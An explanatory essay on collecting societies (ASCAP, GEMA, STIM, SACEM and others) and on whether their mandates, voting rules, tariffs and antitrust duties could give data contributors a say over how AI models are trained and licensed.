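# Collecting societies as a model for giving data contributors a say in how AI models are trained and deployed

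## What collecting societies do and what a say over AI models would mean

A collecting society, also called a collective management organisation, licenses the rights of many rightsholders together and pays them the proceeds. Its members are songwriters, composers, authors, illustrators and their publishers, and its customers are radio stations, cafés, schools, companies and, recently, a few AI developers. ASCAP in the United States, GEMA in Germany and STIM in Sweden license music for public performance and broadcast. The UK's Copyright Licensing Agency licenses the copying of pages from books and journals.

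Developers of generative AI have built their models from enormous numbers of other people's works, mostly without asking or paying. Collecting societies are an obvious candidate to bargain with these developers because they already act for very large numbers of owners. They have long experience of collecting money, but it is a separate question whether they could also win contributors a say in how a model is trained and what it is used for.

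### Many owners, many small uses

A radio station may play hundreds of songs in a day, and each song can have several writers and publishers. Asking all of them for permission would cost more than the permission is worth. *Collective Management* (Gervais and Finlay, 2026), a paper published by the Copyright Clearance Center, itself a US collecting society, says that people in this position usually either give up on using the work or use it without paying. A collecting society removes most of this cost because each owner signs one mandate authorising it to license stated rights, and each user signs one licence.

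Playwrights were the first to organise. In July 1777 Beaumarchais called 22 other playwrights together because the Comédie-Française paid them poorly, according to *The History of Collective Management* (2020) by CISAC, the societies' own world federation. France passed a law on authors' rights in 1791, and the dramatists' society took its lasting form in 1829.

Music followed after a quarrel in a Paris café. *A Costly Glass of Water* (Albinsson, 2014) reconstructs the dispute from court records. In May 1847, staff at the Café Morel refused to serve the lyricist Ernest Bourget a glass of sugar water because the profit on it was too small. The next day he wrote to forbid the café his entire repertoire, and a tribunal upheld the ban that September. Morel's singers kept performing his work, so in 1848 the tribunal awarded Bourget 300 francs from Morel and another 300 from the proprietor of another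 establishment, Les Ambassadeurs. In 1849 an appeal court added 500 francs against Morel. CISAC repeats a different version, in which Bourget was a composer who heard his own music at Les Ambassadeurs and took the owner to court.

Bourget could prove his case only because somebody had sat in both cafés and written down the songs. No lyricist could do that all over Paris every night. In 1850 he and two composers, with a publisher's help, set up a collecting agency. SACEM, the French society that still licenses music today, replaced it in February 1851. It had 350 members by 1852 and 760 by 1858. Albinsson suggests that the society appeared when the likely income first covered the cost of finding, bargaining with and policing the venues. The Performing Right Society in Britain and ASCAP in the United States were both founded in 1914.

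Photocopiers created the same difficulty for print. *Pro-Copyright, Pro-AI* (Huss-Ekerhult and Baris, 2025) dates the first licence for copying to 1973, between a Swedish society and the country's education ministry. The American and Australian societies followed soon after. Huss-Ekerhult and Baris both work for IFRRO, the federation of the societies that sell such licences.

### Two fees and where they go

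Suppose a radio station pays its performing-rights society $100,000 for a year's blanket licence, which covers everything in the society's repertoire. The society keeps $10,000 for its running costs and divides the rest using records of what the station broadcast. A song that accounts for one in every thousand plays earns $90. Half goes to the publisher and half to the writers, so two co-writers get $22.50 each. Real societies pool the fees of many stations and give some plays more weight than others, but the steps are much the same.

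Everything after the first step depends on knowing what the station played. In *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale*, Sag (2025) bases much of his case against an AI equivalent on this dependence. He also notes that ASCAP sends no cheque below $100 and no direct deposit below $1, so the co-writer owed $22.50 can receive that sum only by direct deposit.

A British university pays the Copyright Licensing Agency each year for permission to copy chapters and articles for its courses. The agency is a reprographic society, which licenses the copying of extracts from works already on sale, whereas a performing-rights society licenses the playing of music in public. Returns and surveys from universities show which titles their staff copied. The agency then passes the money to separate bodies for publishers and writers. The writers' body, the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society,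 pays the author of a copied chapter if she is a member. An American author may not be paid this way. Huss-Ekerhult and Baris report that the Copyright Clearance Center contracts only with rightsholders. If the publisher holds the rights, the author's share depends on her publishing contract.

Rightsholders and authors are often different people, and have been since collecting societies began. In 1848 the Paris tribunal decided that Bourget's publishers should not share his damages, but three years later publishers entered SACEM as full members. Ownership is even less clear for AI. In the lecture *Generative AI*, the Berkeley copyright scholar Samuelson (2025) asks whether the right to license a book for training passed to the publisher at all, if neither side had training in mind when they signed. The answer may depend on the wording of each contract. Licensing money therefore may not reach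 the writer, a complaint also made in a University of Amsterdam paper, according to Rijo (2026) in the trade press article *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*.

A data contributor is anyone whose works, posts, recordings, labels or personal data are used to train a model, whether or not they hold copyright in that material. Reddit has sold Google and OpenAI access to its users' discussions, although Sag points out that it does not own the copyright in them.

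### Where works enter a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns text into a prediction of what comes next. To train one, a developer gathers text, copies it, cleans it and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software then repeatedly has the model predict the next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. Some music models work in the same way on short slices of encoded sound. Others learn to produce music by removing noise from recordings.

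Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. Sag, drawing on earlier work with Peter Yu, estimates that the *New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to write that much. The finished weights do not store the works as a collection of texts, but models do memorise some passages and can repeat them word for word. A Munich court found, in a case GEMA brought against OpenAI, that such memorisation can infringe copyright, according to *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, a Wolters Kluwer legal blog series.

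Fine-tuning is further training, done after the main training run, on a smaller, chosen set of works to fit the model to a task or style. A developer might fine-tune a model on one publisher's medical textbooks or one record label's catalogue.

In retrieval, the system searches for material relevant to a user's question, such as articles about this morning's news, and gives the text to the model, which uses it to write an answer. This does not change the model's weights. The last stage is the output, the text or music that the user receives, which may quote a source, paraphrase it, or resemble no particular source.

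*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) considers training and retrieval separately. Szpunar was advising the EU's Court of Justice on a Hungarian publisher's claim against Google, and in his view retrieval is an online use of a press publication while training is not. A publisher who withdraws an article can keep it out of answers retrieved later, but removing its effect from a trained model usually means training again without it. Contributors who want to affect training therefore need a say before it starts.

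### Exit, voice and the trouble with "consent"

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation serves them badly. They can leave, as customers do when they change brands, which he called exit, or they can stay and try to change the organisation through complaints, votes or protests, which he called voice. A credible threat to leave gives complaints more weight, but if leaving is easy, the members who care most may leave first, and the organisation loses its best critics.

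Voice over an AI model means the power to change a decision about it by vote, refusal or enforceable condition. This definition is stricter than Hirschman's because it excludes complaints that a developer is free to ignore. It is also broader because it includes refusal, which for one person is exit. A developer would not notice one novelist withdrawing her books from a corpus of trillions of tokens, but it might notice a society withholding a whole repertoire.

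Contributors have a say through a collecting society only if members can direct the society and the society can bind the developer. Even a fully democratic society could still sign a licence that puts no conditions on how the developer trains or deploys its models.

Discussions of AI and creative work often fail to distinguish between consent, payment and influence. *Consent* is the chance to say yes or no before the use. *Payment* is money for the use, whether or not anyone asked permission first. *Influence* is power over what the developer does next, and it is the most easily left out. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), which collects the views of creative workers, starts from the well-known demands for consent, credit and compensation. A developer could meet all three demands and still decide alone what the model is for.

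The law already separates payment from the power to refuse. Under the EU's text and data mining exception, which allows automated analysis of works without permission, rightsholders can opt out of commercial uses, but those who don't opt out receive no payment. Wolters Kluwer calls this a choice between exclusion and uncompensated use. Under a statutory licence, the law permits use in return for payment, and rightsholders cannot refuse. Where the law requires owners to act through a collecting society, the society can still turn a developer down, but an individual member cannot. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) proposes consent that is more specific than a single yes or no. For example, a musician might accept training for a tool that tags recordings but refuse it for one that writes songs.

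Bourget's 1847 claim fits this scheme. He asked the tribunal either to forbid the performance of his lyrics or to make the cafés pay ten francs each time. He was seeking control over consent or payment, and did not ask for a role in running the cafés.

Contributors to AI models may want more than Bourget did, because a model trained on their work can do things they object to or compete with them. They might wish to affect decisions from the first copying of their work to the end of the licence.

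| Stage | What the developer decides | What contributors might ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Which works to copy, and from where | No pirated copies; respect for opt-outs |
| Training | What kind of model to build, and whether to reuse the works in its successors | A fresh agreement for each new model |
| Fine-tuning | Whether to specialise the model on one person's work | No imitation of a named author or singer |
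| Retrieval | How much current text to draw on and show | Links, credit, a limit on quotation |
| Output | How to filter what users receive | No long passages repeated word for word |
| Deployment | Who may use the model, and for what | No use in weapons or surveillance; a say before public release of the weights |
| Oversight | What to disclose, and to whom | Lists of the works used; a right to audit |
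| End of licence | What happens to the finished model | Retirement or retraining after a breach |

### Who wants the analogy and who doesn't

Advocates of collective licensing give several reasons for it. Gervais and Finlay say that societies can offer developers legal certainty through a single licence while paying both large and small owners. Huss-Ekerhult and Baris make a similar case for text and images, on behalf of the societies that would sell the licences. In *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), the think tank Open Future calls for collective payment because individual deals are between the largest developers and the largest rightsholders and miss most of the content in use. ProMarket's *Content licensing agreements will concentrate markets without standardized access* (2025) supports a statutory or collective licence on competition grounds, since only a few rich firms can afford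 private deals.

Related work focuses on power more broadly, with copyright as one case among several. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes that producers of information pool their data, negotiate terms together and block training without negotiated terms. *Community by Design* (2025) traces similar ideas for data unions, trusts, cooperatives and coalitions to several writers from 2018 onwards.

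In *Licensing of Text for Generative AI*, Smith (2025) accepts voluntary societies but warns against compulsory licences, which take away the owner's choice of partner and terms. Smith is general counsel of the News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade body.

Sag argues that nobody can trace which works shaped a model's answer, so an ASCAP for language models would have to split its income equally among everyone with a claim and would work more like a tax than a licence. Samuelson doubts that anyone could identify the owners, settle who holds the rights and pay them without the costs far exceeding the payments. "I just don't know how we get there," she said in Silicon Flatirons' *AI and the Future of Copyright Politics* (2026).

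Most of this dispute is about money, and some of the objections apply to influence more than others. Sag's point about tracing is a serious problem for dividing money among contributors. It matters much less for a vote or a licence condition, since neither requires knowing what share of an answer came from which book. His point about scale is harder to answer, because a society can withhold only the works its members have entrusted to it, and a developer that can train well enough on everything else has little reason to accept its conditions.

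## Who decides inside a collecting society

A collecting society can turn down an AI developer only if its members have entrusted it with the relevant right and someone inside the society has the authority to refuse. The European Union's *Directive 2014/26/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) sets minimum rules on both points. Each member state writes these rules into national law, and each society adds detail in its statutes. American performing-rights societies have no comparable code. ASCAP writes its own articles of association, within limits set by an antitrust settlement with the US government.

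### Joining and the mandate

In the EU, a society must accept a songwriter who meets its published criteria, which have to be objective and non-discriminatory, and must give reasons if it turns her down. She then chooses which rights to entrust to the society, and can limit its mandate to certain countries or types of work. She has to consent specifically to each right or category, and the society must keep a record of that consent. She can also license non-commercial uses of her work herself.

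Whether an existing mandate covers AI training depends on how the society classifies training. If it treats training as a separate category, it has to ask its members for consent. If it treats training as a form of copying, members may have signed over the right years ago without thinking of AI. Members can also commit themselves to rules that do not exist yet. Songwriters who join ASCAP agree to follow its rules as they stand and "as they may be amended", so it matters who can amend them.

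Mandates also differ in whether members can still make their own deals. An exclusive mandate lets only the society license the right, while a non-exclusive one lets the member license it too. The Copyright Clearance Center in the United States uses non-exclusive mandates, as Huss-Ekerhult and Baris report. Non-exclusive mandates weaken a society's ability to refuse, because a developer that dislikes its conditions can approach its most valuable members one by one.

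### All of a member's works, or only some

STIM manages all of a member's music or none of it. Its licences cover every composition it represents, and STIM says the cost of administering exceptions for particular songs would reduce payments to songwriters and publishers. The statutes of GEMA (2025) are somewhat more flexible, letting a composer exclude a type of use or a country, but only for all her works at once. Even if GEMA let members exclude AI training, she could not license her advertising jingles for it while withholding her string quartets.

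Societies insist on this because a radio station using a blanket licence with gaps would have to check every song before playing it. The argument is weaker for AI training, because a developer assembles its data before training starts, and a society that supplies the files can leave out the excluded works. Keeping them out of a dataset copied from the open web is much harder, because the same song or text turns up in many places under different names.

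Huss-Ekerhult and Baris note that rightsholders at the Copyright Clearance Center can sometimes set the price of each work individually. STIM departed from its usual practice for AI by offering a licence that covers only members who opt in. The licence launched with two startups and a "deliberately limited repertoire", according to CISAC's *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence*. In the same announcement, STIM's acting chief executive calls it "a scalable, democratic model for the industry", though both STIM and CISAC have an interest in its success.

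Opting in protects individual members better than an ordinary mandate does, because a member who never answers the society's letter is treated as having refused. It also gives the society less to bargain with. STIM represents more than 100,000 songwriters, composers and publishers, but it can offer a developer only the music of those who have opted in. A compromise would be to include members' works by default and let each member opt all of their works out of AI training. However, many of the members who do nothing would not know that they have a choice.

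### The assembly, the board and the regulator

Under the European Union's directive, members meet in a general assembly at least once a year. The assembly votes on changes to the statutes and membership terms. It appoints and dismisses the directors, unless a supervisory board has that job, and it approves the annual transparency report. It also sets general policy on distributing income, investing it and deducting costs from it. It decides on mergers, loans and property unless it delegates those decisions.

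Nearly everything on this list concerns the society's money or its officers, and licensing is not on it. A society can therefore comply without asking members which companies should get a licence, or on what conditions.

Under the statutes of GEMA (2024), the supervisory board sets tariffs and concludes framework agreements with groups of users. The assembly votes on the standard mandate, so it can influence which rights GEMA can license. Ten full members or delegates can put a motion on the agenda if they submit it eight weeks ahead. Changing the mandate requires the support of two-thirds of the composers, two-thirds of the lyricists and two-thirds of the publishers, voting separately. According to GEMA's annual report, AI was a main subject of the official part of a recent general meeting.

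The directive also requires a supervisory body to monitor the managers, with fair and balanced representation of the different categories of members. Managers and supervisors must declare their conflicts of interest every year. GEMA generally keeps anyone who regularly takes licences from it off its supervisory board. It allows one publisher as an exception, but that publisher may not vote on tariffs. A society licensing AI developers would need a similar rule for publishers that own shares in a developer or have private deals with one.

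Outside the society there is a regulator. The German Patent and Trade Mark Office supervises GEMA, as GEMA's *Transparenzbericht 2025* records.

### Who gets a vote

The directive gives every member of a society a vote, but member states may let a society limit votes by how long someone has been a member or by how much money they have received or are due. Either limit must be fair and proportionate, and the society must publish it. Members can appoint proxies, and a state may let elected delegates take the place of the full assembly.

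Rightsholders who have a contract with a society but are not members have far fewer rights than members. They can communicate with the society electronically, ask it for information and use its complaints procedure. The directive does not give them a vote, although member states may extend more of its rules to them. A society can therefore also limit voting by defining membership narrowly.

GEMA had 103,094 members in 2025, according to its *Year 2025*, but its statutes recognise only "full members" as members in law. There are just over 4,700 full members, about 4.6% of the total, according to a GEMA leaflet. To become one, a composer or lyricist needs five years as an associate and at least €30,000 in royalties over five consecutive years, with at least €1,800 in each of four consecutive years. A publisher needs €75,000. The thresholds are a third lower for classical and other "serious"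 music, and the supervisory board can also admit people for cultural reasons.

Each full member has one vote regardless of earnings, and all the publishers in one corporate group share at most 20 votes. The more than 95,000 associates elect up to 64 delegates every three years. If everybody attended, those delegates would cast about 1.3% of the votes on behalf of 95% of the membership. The delegates can propose motions but can't stand for the supervisory board, which has six composers, five publishers and four lyricists. Established professionals therefore hold most of the power, and because each profession votes separately, publishers can block a change that every composer wants.

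The threshold is defensible because people who live from royalties have more to lose from a bad decision, and GEMA pays associates and full members the same amount for the same use. But only full members can draw on GEMA's welfare fund, which accounted for €8.05 million of its social and cultural spending in 2025.

ASCAP ties votes to how much a member's music is played. According to the US Department of Justice's *Response to Public Comments on the Joint Motion* (2001), members with more performance credits could have more votes, up to 100, and members without a credit in the latest survey had none. Writers elected twelve directors and publishers elected the other twelve. Music Connection's *ASCAP Elects Board of Directors* reports the same split for the 2025 election.

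ASCAP added more than 80,000 members in 2025 and now has over 1.1 million, according to Hypebot's *ASCAP Reports Record $1.95B Revenue and $1.76B in Royalties*. The share who can vote depends on how many have music in the survey. Under the 2001 rule, a new member whose songs have not yet aired cannot vote. Writers and publishers of frequently performed music have the most weight, and publishers hold half the board seats regardless of how many there are.

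Songwriters have no vote at BMI, ASCAP's main American rival. Broadcasters founded BMI and owned it until 2024, when a group led by the investment firm New Mountain Capital bought it. Songwriters and publishers join as affiliates, while shareholders control the company. By contrast, the *Statutes and General Regulations* (2024) of France's SACEM treat the rights that members entrust to the society as voting rights, not as capital.

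The UK's Copyright Licensing Agency has no individual voters either, in its case because other organisations govern it. These are the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society for writers, Publishers' Licensing Services for publishers, and DACS and PICSEL for visual artists. Joint government by authors and publishers is usual among reprographic societies, according to Huss-Ekerhult and Baris. An illustrator who objects to an AI licence must first be a member of her own organisation, which at DACS (2026) means meeting the definition in its articles. She then has to persuade that organisation, which has to persuade the others. This arrangement keeps a small group such as illustrators from being outvoted by a much larger number of writers, but it gives each illustrator only indirect influence over the decision.

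### Turnout and capture

Even members who have a vote may not use it. Under the rules in *Transparenzbericht 2025* (2026), the assembly of AKM, Austria's performing-rights society, can make decisions when a tenth of its full members are present or represented. Most decisions need an absolute majority of the votes cast, so a little over 5% of full members could pass a motion. Other people who receive royalties take part through delegates, and only on certain matters, such as the terms of the mandate. The quorum doesn't show how many members usually attend, but one this low suggests that AKM does not count on a high turnout.

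ASCAP had the opposite problem. In 2001, changing its articles required at least a third of all members to vote, a two-thirds majority overall, and majorities of both writers and publishers. With 1.1 million members, the same rule would require about 367,000 people to vote. A high quorum can protect the people already in charge because changes fail if too few members vote, though a low one makes it easy for a small organised group to win. GEMA tries to make voting easier by letting full members take part online or appoint a representative, who may act for no more than ten of them.

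Several songwriters complained to the Justice Department in 2001 that an "entrenched minority" controlled ASCAP's board. They blamed weighted voting, which they said favoured writers of popular songs over those who wrote for commercials or background use. If they were right, that minority might keep control because the board influences how the society values different kinds of performance. Those values affect how many credits members earn, and credits give them votes at the next election.

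Something similar happened at SGAE, Spain's society for authors and music publishers, which also gives more votes to members with higher earnings. In 2017 police searched its headquarters while investigating a scheme known as "the wheel". Television channels broadcast large amounts of little-known music in the middle of the night, when hardly anyone was watching, and the broadcasts earned large royalties for its registered authors and publishers. The royalties also brought these members more votes, and so more power over the rules for distributing royalties. CISAC suspended SGAE for a year in 2019 over its royalty distribution and governance, and later readmitted it.

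SGAE had elections, a board and a government ministry overseeing it, which were supposed to prevent this. But members could manufacture what the society counted when it allocated votes. AI would make this easier, since anyone can now generate thousands of songs or articles.

### Leaving instead of voting

The Justice Department asked the court to lift a 1960 order that regulated ASCAP's voting and distribution, arguing that such regulation had been costly and had not worked. Instead of trying to reform ASCAP's elections, it wanted to make leaving easier. Until then, a songwriter who resigned could not take her existing songs to a rival until the licences signed during her membership had run out, and broadcasters' licences could last five years. The department argued that ASCAP would treat its members better if they could move freely to BMI or to SESAC, a smaller competitor.

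One group of commenters doubted that the societies competed for writers and submitted an economist's study in support, which the department found unconvincing. Even if the societies do compete for writers on money, that gives writers little say in how a society is run. ASCAP describes itself as the only American performing-rights society whose members elect its board, so a songwriter who leaves it because her vote counts for too little would have no vote in another American society.

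EU law also gives members a right to leave. They can withdraw some or all of their rights with no more than six months' notice, though the society may delay the change until the end of its financial year. They keep their claim to money due under licences the society granted before they left.

Members can influence a collecting society by threatening to leave. This works well enough for radio, because stations need continuing permission to play the works. An AI developer may need the works only once, and it can finish training before a departing member's notice period ends. The threat then affects only the next licence, so it gives members the most influence in a society that licenses each new model separately.

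### Voting rules for millions of contributors

A society for everyone whose data trains AI models would have far more members than GEMA, and they would have far less in common. Imagine one that licenses text on behalf of a million forum users, 10,000 authors and ten news publishers. Each user has written 20 posts and receives €1 a year. Each author has written ten books and receives €500. Each publisher owns two million articles and receives €1 million. In this invented example, each group's share of the vote would depend heavily on whether the society counts members, works or income.

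| Rule | Forum users | Authors | Publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per person or company | 99.0% | 1.0% | under 0.01% |
| One vote per work | 49.9% | 0.2% | 49.9% |
| One vote per euro received | 6.3% | 31.3% | 62.5% |

Authors never have a majority, and under two of the rules they have almost no influence. Their influence grows only when votes depend on income, but then the ten publishers can outvote everyone else.

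Allocating votes by income suits AI badly, although income is what societies know best about their members and using it gives more power to those with more money at stake. A member who refuses to license her work for training receives no training income, so a rule based on that income would take away her vote and leave the decision to members who profit from licensing. Income thresholds would have an even stronger effect. Applied to AI income alone, GEMA's rules for full membership would admit the ten publishers and exclude all the authors, who would each have earned €2,500 in five years against the €30,000 required. The forum users would not even qualify as delegates, who must have earned at least €50 over two years.

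Allocating votes by number of works would let people vote before they had been paid, but someone would have to decide what counts as a work. A novel would carry the same weight as a one-line reply, and a user could gain votes by splitting a long post into ten short ones. Publishers would also get votes for articles that other people wrote. Given what happened at SGAE, rewarding members for volume alone would be rash.

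One vote per person is the hardest rule to exploit, if the society can verify that each account belongs to a different person. A society with many members can still hold elections. GVL, the German society for performers and producers, asked about 180,000 people to elect 22 delegates online in June 2025 (GVL, 2025). At that rate of one delegate for roughly 8,200 people, a million forum users would elect about 122. Getting people to vote may be harder than organising the election, since few would spend an evening reading about licence terms for €1 a year.

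Equal votes are easiest to defend when the question isn't about money. If a developer wants to use a model for surveillance, a novelist has no obvious claim to more say than someone who posted advice about bicycle repair. A society could therefore weight votes by income when it divides the proceeds and count people equally when it decides what a model may be used for. It could also copy GEMA and have users, authors and publishers vote separately, so that the authors aren't outvoted by a larger group. But if a decision needed two-thirds of each group, and the society had ten publishers, four of them could block a ban on surveillance that every user and author supported.

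Any of these rules would matter only for questions put to the members. In most societies the board decides the conditions of a licence, so a society meant to give contributors a say over AI would need statutes that require a members' vote on those conditions.

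## How licence terms and prices are set

Collecting societies sell most of their licences from published price lists called tariffs, each of which sets the prices and conditions for one class of use. A café owner in Germany who wants background music looks up the size of her room in GEMA's tariff and pays the amount shown, without bargaining. Most of the bargaining takes place earlier, between the society and the trade associations of cafés, hotels and concert promoters.

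### From a use to a fee

To set a tariff, a society first defines the use it covers. GEMA has separate tariffs for background music in bars, dance nights, concerts and film screenings, since music matters far more to a concert than to a bar. The society then chooses a base, the quantity the fee depends on. For events this is often the entry price, which is easy to establish objectively, according to *Hintergrund „Nettorisierung“* (2022), a background note from the Bayerischer Landkreistag, Bavaria's association of rural districts. Where nobody buys a ticket, GEMA uses another base, such as floor area or the number of television sets, hotel rooms or telephone lines with hold music.

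The tariff then sets a rate and a minimum fee. GEMA's *Tarif T* (2026), for film screenings outside cinemas, charges 1.3% of ticket sales before VAT, but at least €30.40 for an audience of up to 150. A film club that sells 100 tickets at €8 pays the minimum, because 1.3% of its €800 in sales is only €10.40. It would pay more than the minimum only if sales passed about €2,338. Concert rates are much higher. In GEMA's *Tarif U-K* (2023), they were 5.75% for audiences of up to 2,000, 7.6% for up to 15,000 and 8% above that.

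The café owner's fee comes from GEMA's *Gaststätten, Hotels, Pensionen Tarifübersicht 2026* (2026). If her room measures 90 square metres and she plays recordings, a one-year contract costs €295.08. If she belongs to a trade association that has an agreement with GEMA, she gets a 20% discount, which lowers the fee to €236.06, or €252.59 with 7% VAT. A contract she can cancel monthly would cost 20% more before the discount and tax.

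Suppose she also holds a dance night in a 200-square-metre hall and charges €8 for entry. In the table, the fee is €113 for tickets of up to €4.24, plus €17.40 for each further €0.85 or part of it. An €8 ticket is five steps higher, so the fee is €200. If a DJ plays recordings, GEMA adds 20% on behalf of GVL, the performers' and producers' society, bringing the fee to €240 before VAT. For a company party with free entry, GEMA calculates a notional ticket price by dividing the cost of the entertainment by the number of guests. If a band and stage cost €2,000 and there are 500 guests, the notional price is €4.

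Universities usually pay for copying by headcount. At an invented price of £8 for each full-time student, with two half-time students counting as one, a university with 20,000 full-time students would pay £160,000 a year. The fee would be the same however many chapters and articles its staff copied, and whichever ones they chose, so the average cost would be £4 each if they copied 40,000 and £2 each if they copied 80,000.

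A society could base an AI developer's licence fee on several measures, none of them ideal. A fee for each work copied would reward the developer for using fewer works, and the society would need to see the training data to check the count. A percentage of revenue is simpler, but it would raise nothing from a company that gives its model away, so the minimum fee would matter much more than it does for a concert.

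### Who negotiates the tariff

German law requires societies to publish tariffs and sets out how to calculate them. Under the Collecting Societies Act, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's English version, a tariff should normally be based on the financial benefit the user gets from the works. The society must also consider how large a part the works play in the user's whole activity, and take reasonable account of users' religious, cultural and social concerns. GEMA's *Tarifübersicht* for youth work lists a 15% discount on music played at events with a social purpose.

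Societies must also offer a collective agreement to associations of users, unless the association is too small or there is another good reason not to. The rates in that agreement then become the tariff. This can help users. For example, BVMV's *Weihnachtsmärkte im Wandel* (2025) reports that more than two years of talks produced rates for Christmas markets 35% below the previous tariff, for four seasons starting in 2025. BVMV represents event organisers, so it was reporting its own success.

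The society's managers negotiate licence terms with the users' representatives. Songwriters take part only through their society, and the talks are normally about the fee. A society could in principle propose other conditions, but it would have to explain to the other side why they were reasonable.

### What a blanket licence gives up

One argument for a blanket licence is that it requires far fewer contracts. Suppose 1,000 radio stations want to play music belonging to 10,000 owners. If every station dealt with every owner, they would need 10 million contracts. With a society in between, they would need only 11,000, one for each station and one for each owner. Stations can also choose songs at short notice without fear of a lawsuit, and the society doesn't have to check that each station plays only permitted titles.

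In return, owners give up the ability to set their own prices and refuse particular uses. Broadcasters in the United States have generally paid a percentage of revenue or a flat sum, however much of the repertoire they play. A songwriter therefore can't charge a station more for a particular song or stop the station from playing it. Frequent plays may increase her share of the money the society distributes, but they don't change what that station pays.

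Users cannot easily license only the works they want either. NBC once asked ASCAP for a licence limited to the 2,217 compositions it used most on its variety shows, and the courts held that ASCAP did not have to sell one. ASCAP can license selected works if both the user and the owners ask it to, or if it writes to the owners about a user's request and they do not reply within 30 days. A member's failure to reply therefore counts as consent, whereas under STIM's AI licence it counts as refusal.

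Owners who want more control can license some uses themselves. Gervais and Finlay recommend direct licences where a use is valuable and well defined, such as a film option on a novel or the use of a song as a television series theme. These deals involve enough money to pay for a negotiation.

### Why competition law allows it

When songwriters join a collecting society, the society sets one price for works that would otherwise compete. This resembles price-fixing, which competition law prohibits. In 1941 the US government sued ASCAP, alleging that its blanket licence illegally restrained trade and that it was using its pool of copyrights to charge arbitrary prices. ASCAP settled by accepting a consent decree, a court order that both sides agree to without a trial. BMI accepted one in the same year.

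The decrees did not stop private lawsuits. The television network CBS sued both societies, arguing that the blanket licence was price-fixing. An appeals court agreed and held the licence illegal *per se*, meaning illegal regardless of any benefits. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. CBS* (1979).

The Court accepted that the songwriters had "fixed" a price in the literal sense, but pointed out that two business partners do so too. The test was whether the arrangement did anything besides suppress competition. The Court thought it did, because the society combined selling, monitoring and enforcement, which few songwriters could afford on their own. A blanket licence also gave immediate access to millions of songs, which no individual songwriter could offer, making it "to some extent, a different product". CBS also had an alternative, because ASCAP's members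 had kept the right to license their own songs and the trial court had found nothing to prevent CBS from approaching them.

The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to weigh the blanket licence's benefits against its harm to competition, so the ruling did not approve blanket licences in general. The Court also remarked that a television network's need for a blanket licence was less obvious than that of thousands of bars and local stations. AI developers look more like CBS than like a bar, because there are few of them, they have lawyers, and they gather their material before training. But they need works from far more owners than CBS did, which makes individual deals much less practical.

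CBS's freedom to deal with songwriters directly was important to the Court's reasoning. Non-exclusive mandates therefore help a society in court, even though they weaken its bargaining position with a developer.

### The duty to license

ASCAP and BMI together hold about 90% of the American market for public performance licences, according to Delrahim's *Statement of the Department of Justice* (2021), which ended an official inquiry into both decrees. A radio station can hardly operate without licences from both. The decrees are designed to stop them from putting a station out of business by refusing it a licence or charging it more than its rivals.

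The *Second Amended Final Judgment*, issued in 2001 by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, is the current ASCAP decree. It orders ASCAP to license its whole repertoire to any music user who asks in writing. European law has the same aim but gives societies more discretion to refuse.

| | ASCAP decree | German act | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a user | Only one that has failed to pay undisputed fees | Must license anyone who asks, on reasonable conditions | Possible, with a statement of reasons |
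| Equal treatment | Same fees and terms for similar users | Objective, non-discriminatory conditions | Objective, non-discriminatory criteria |
| While a fee is in dispute | User may perform the works; a court can set an interim fee | User may start after paying the sum it accepts and securing the rest | Left to national law |
| New kinds of use | Fees from the first five years in an industry are not evidence of a reasonable final fee | Terms for online services under three years old set no precedent for similar new services | Terms for online services under three years old set no precedent for other online services |

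The European Union's directive also requires both sides to negotiate in good faith and the society to charge reasonable tariffs. The UK Government's *The Collective Management of Copyright (EU Directive) Regulations 2016* (2016) impose the same duties to negotiate in good faith and use objective criteria. Germany is reviewing its act this year, and Bitkom's *Evaluation des VGG* (2026), a submission from the digital industry's lobby, discusses the duty to license among other provisions.

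The US Justice Department ended its latest review in January 2021 without changing either decree. Delrahim, then head of its antitrust division, was uneasy about them. He said that property gets its value from the right to exclude others, and that compulsory licensing takes much of that value away. He recommended a review every five years, which would put the next one in 2026. Since 2018 the department has had to notify Congress before trying to end a decree.

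The department does enforce them. In 2016 it asked the court to hold ASCAP in contempt for taking exclusive rights from its members, which ASCAP is not allowed to do. The proposed *Settlement Agreement and Order* in that case counted about 150 offending agreements.

### What this means for refusing a developer

Suppose 90% of a society's members vote against licensing a company that builds surveillance systems. If the society operated under a decree like ASCAP's that covered the company's use, the company could still get a licence by applying in writing. The vote might affect only the opening price, which a court could reduce.

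German law gives societies slightly more freedom because it allows reasonable conditions. A society's tariff might bar all licensees from using the works to build surveillance systems. This ban would be easier to defend as non-discriminatory than a refusal aimed at one company because it would apply to every developer, but the society would still have to show that the ban was reasonable. Under the directive's minimum rules, the society could decline to license a company and give its reasons, but members' dislike of the company might not, on its own, count as an objective criterion.

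Charging more for unpopular uses is also difficult. GEMA can give a youth club a discount, but the directive ties tariffs to the economic value of the use and of the society's service. A surveillance company could object that a surcharge was based on its customers' reputation rather than the value of the songs.

A user can also start using works before a price dispute is settled. Suppose a German society asks a developer for €1 million and the developer thinks €200,000 is fair. The developer can pay the society €200,000, deposit the other €800,000, and use the works while a tribunal decides. This is sensible for a radio station, which can keep playing music during the dispute, but a developer might finish training before the decision. However, the German rule covers only disagreements about the amount, so a developer that rejected a licence term banning surveillance could not rely on it by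 depositing money.

Neither ASCAP nor its members can choose which types of user ASCAP licenses. Some music publishers wanted it to keep licensing their songs to bars and broadcasters while they negotiated with streaming services themselves, hoping for higher rates. Delrahim recounts that the courts supervising the decrees rejected this in 2013. A songwriter who was happy for cafés to play her music but objected to one class of technology company would face the same obstacle if those companies needed a performance licence.

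### Where owners can still say no

The duty to license applies only to the rights a society manages. ASCAP licenses "non-dramatic" performances, such as a show tune sung on the radio. Staging the whole musical or putting a song in a film requires permission from the rights owners, who can refuse.

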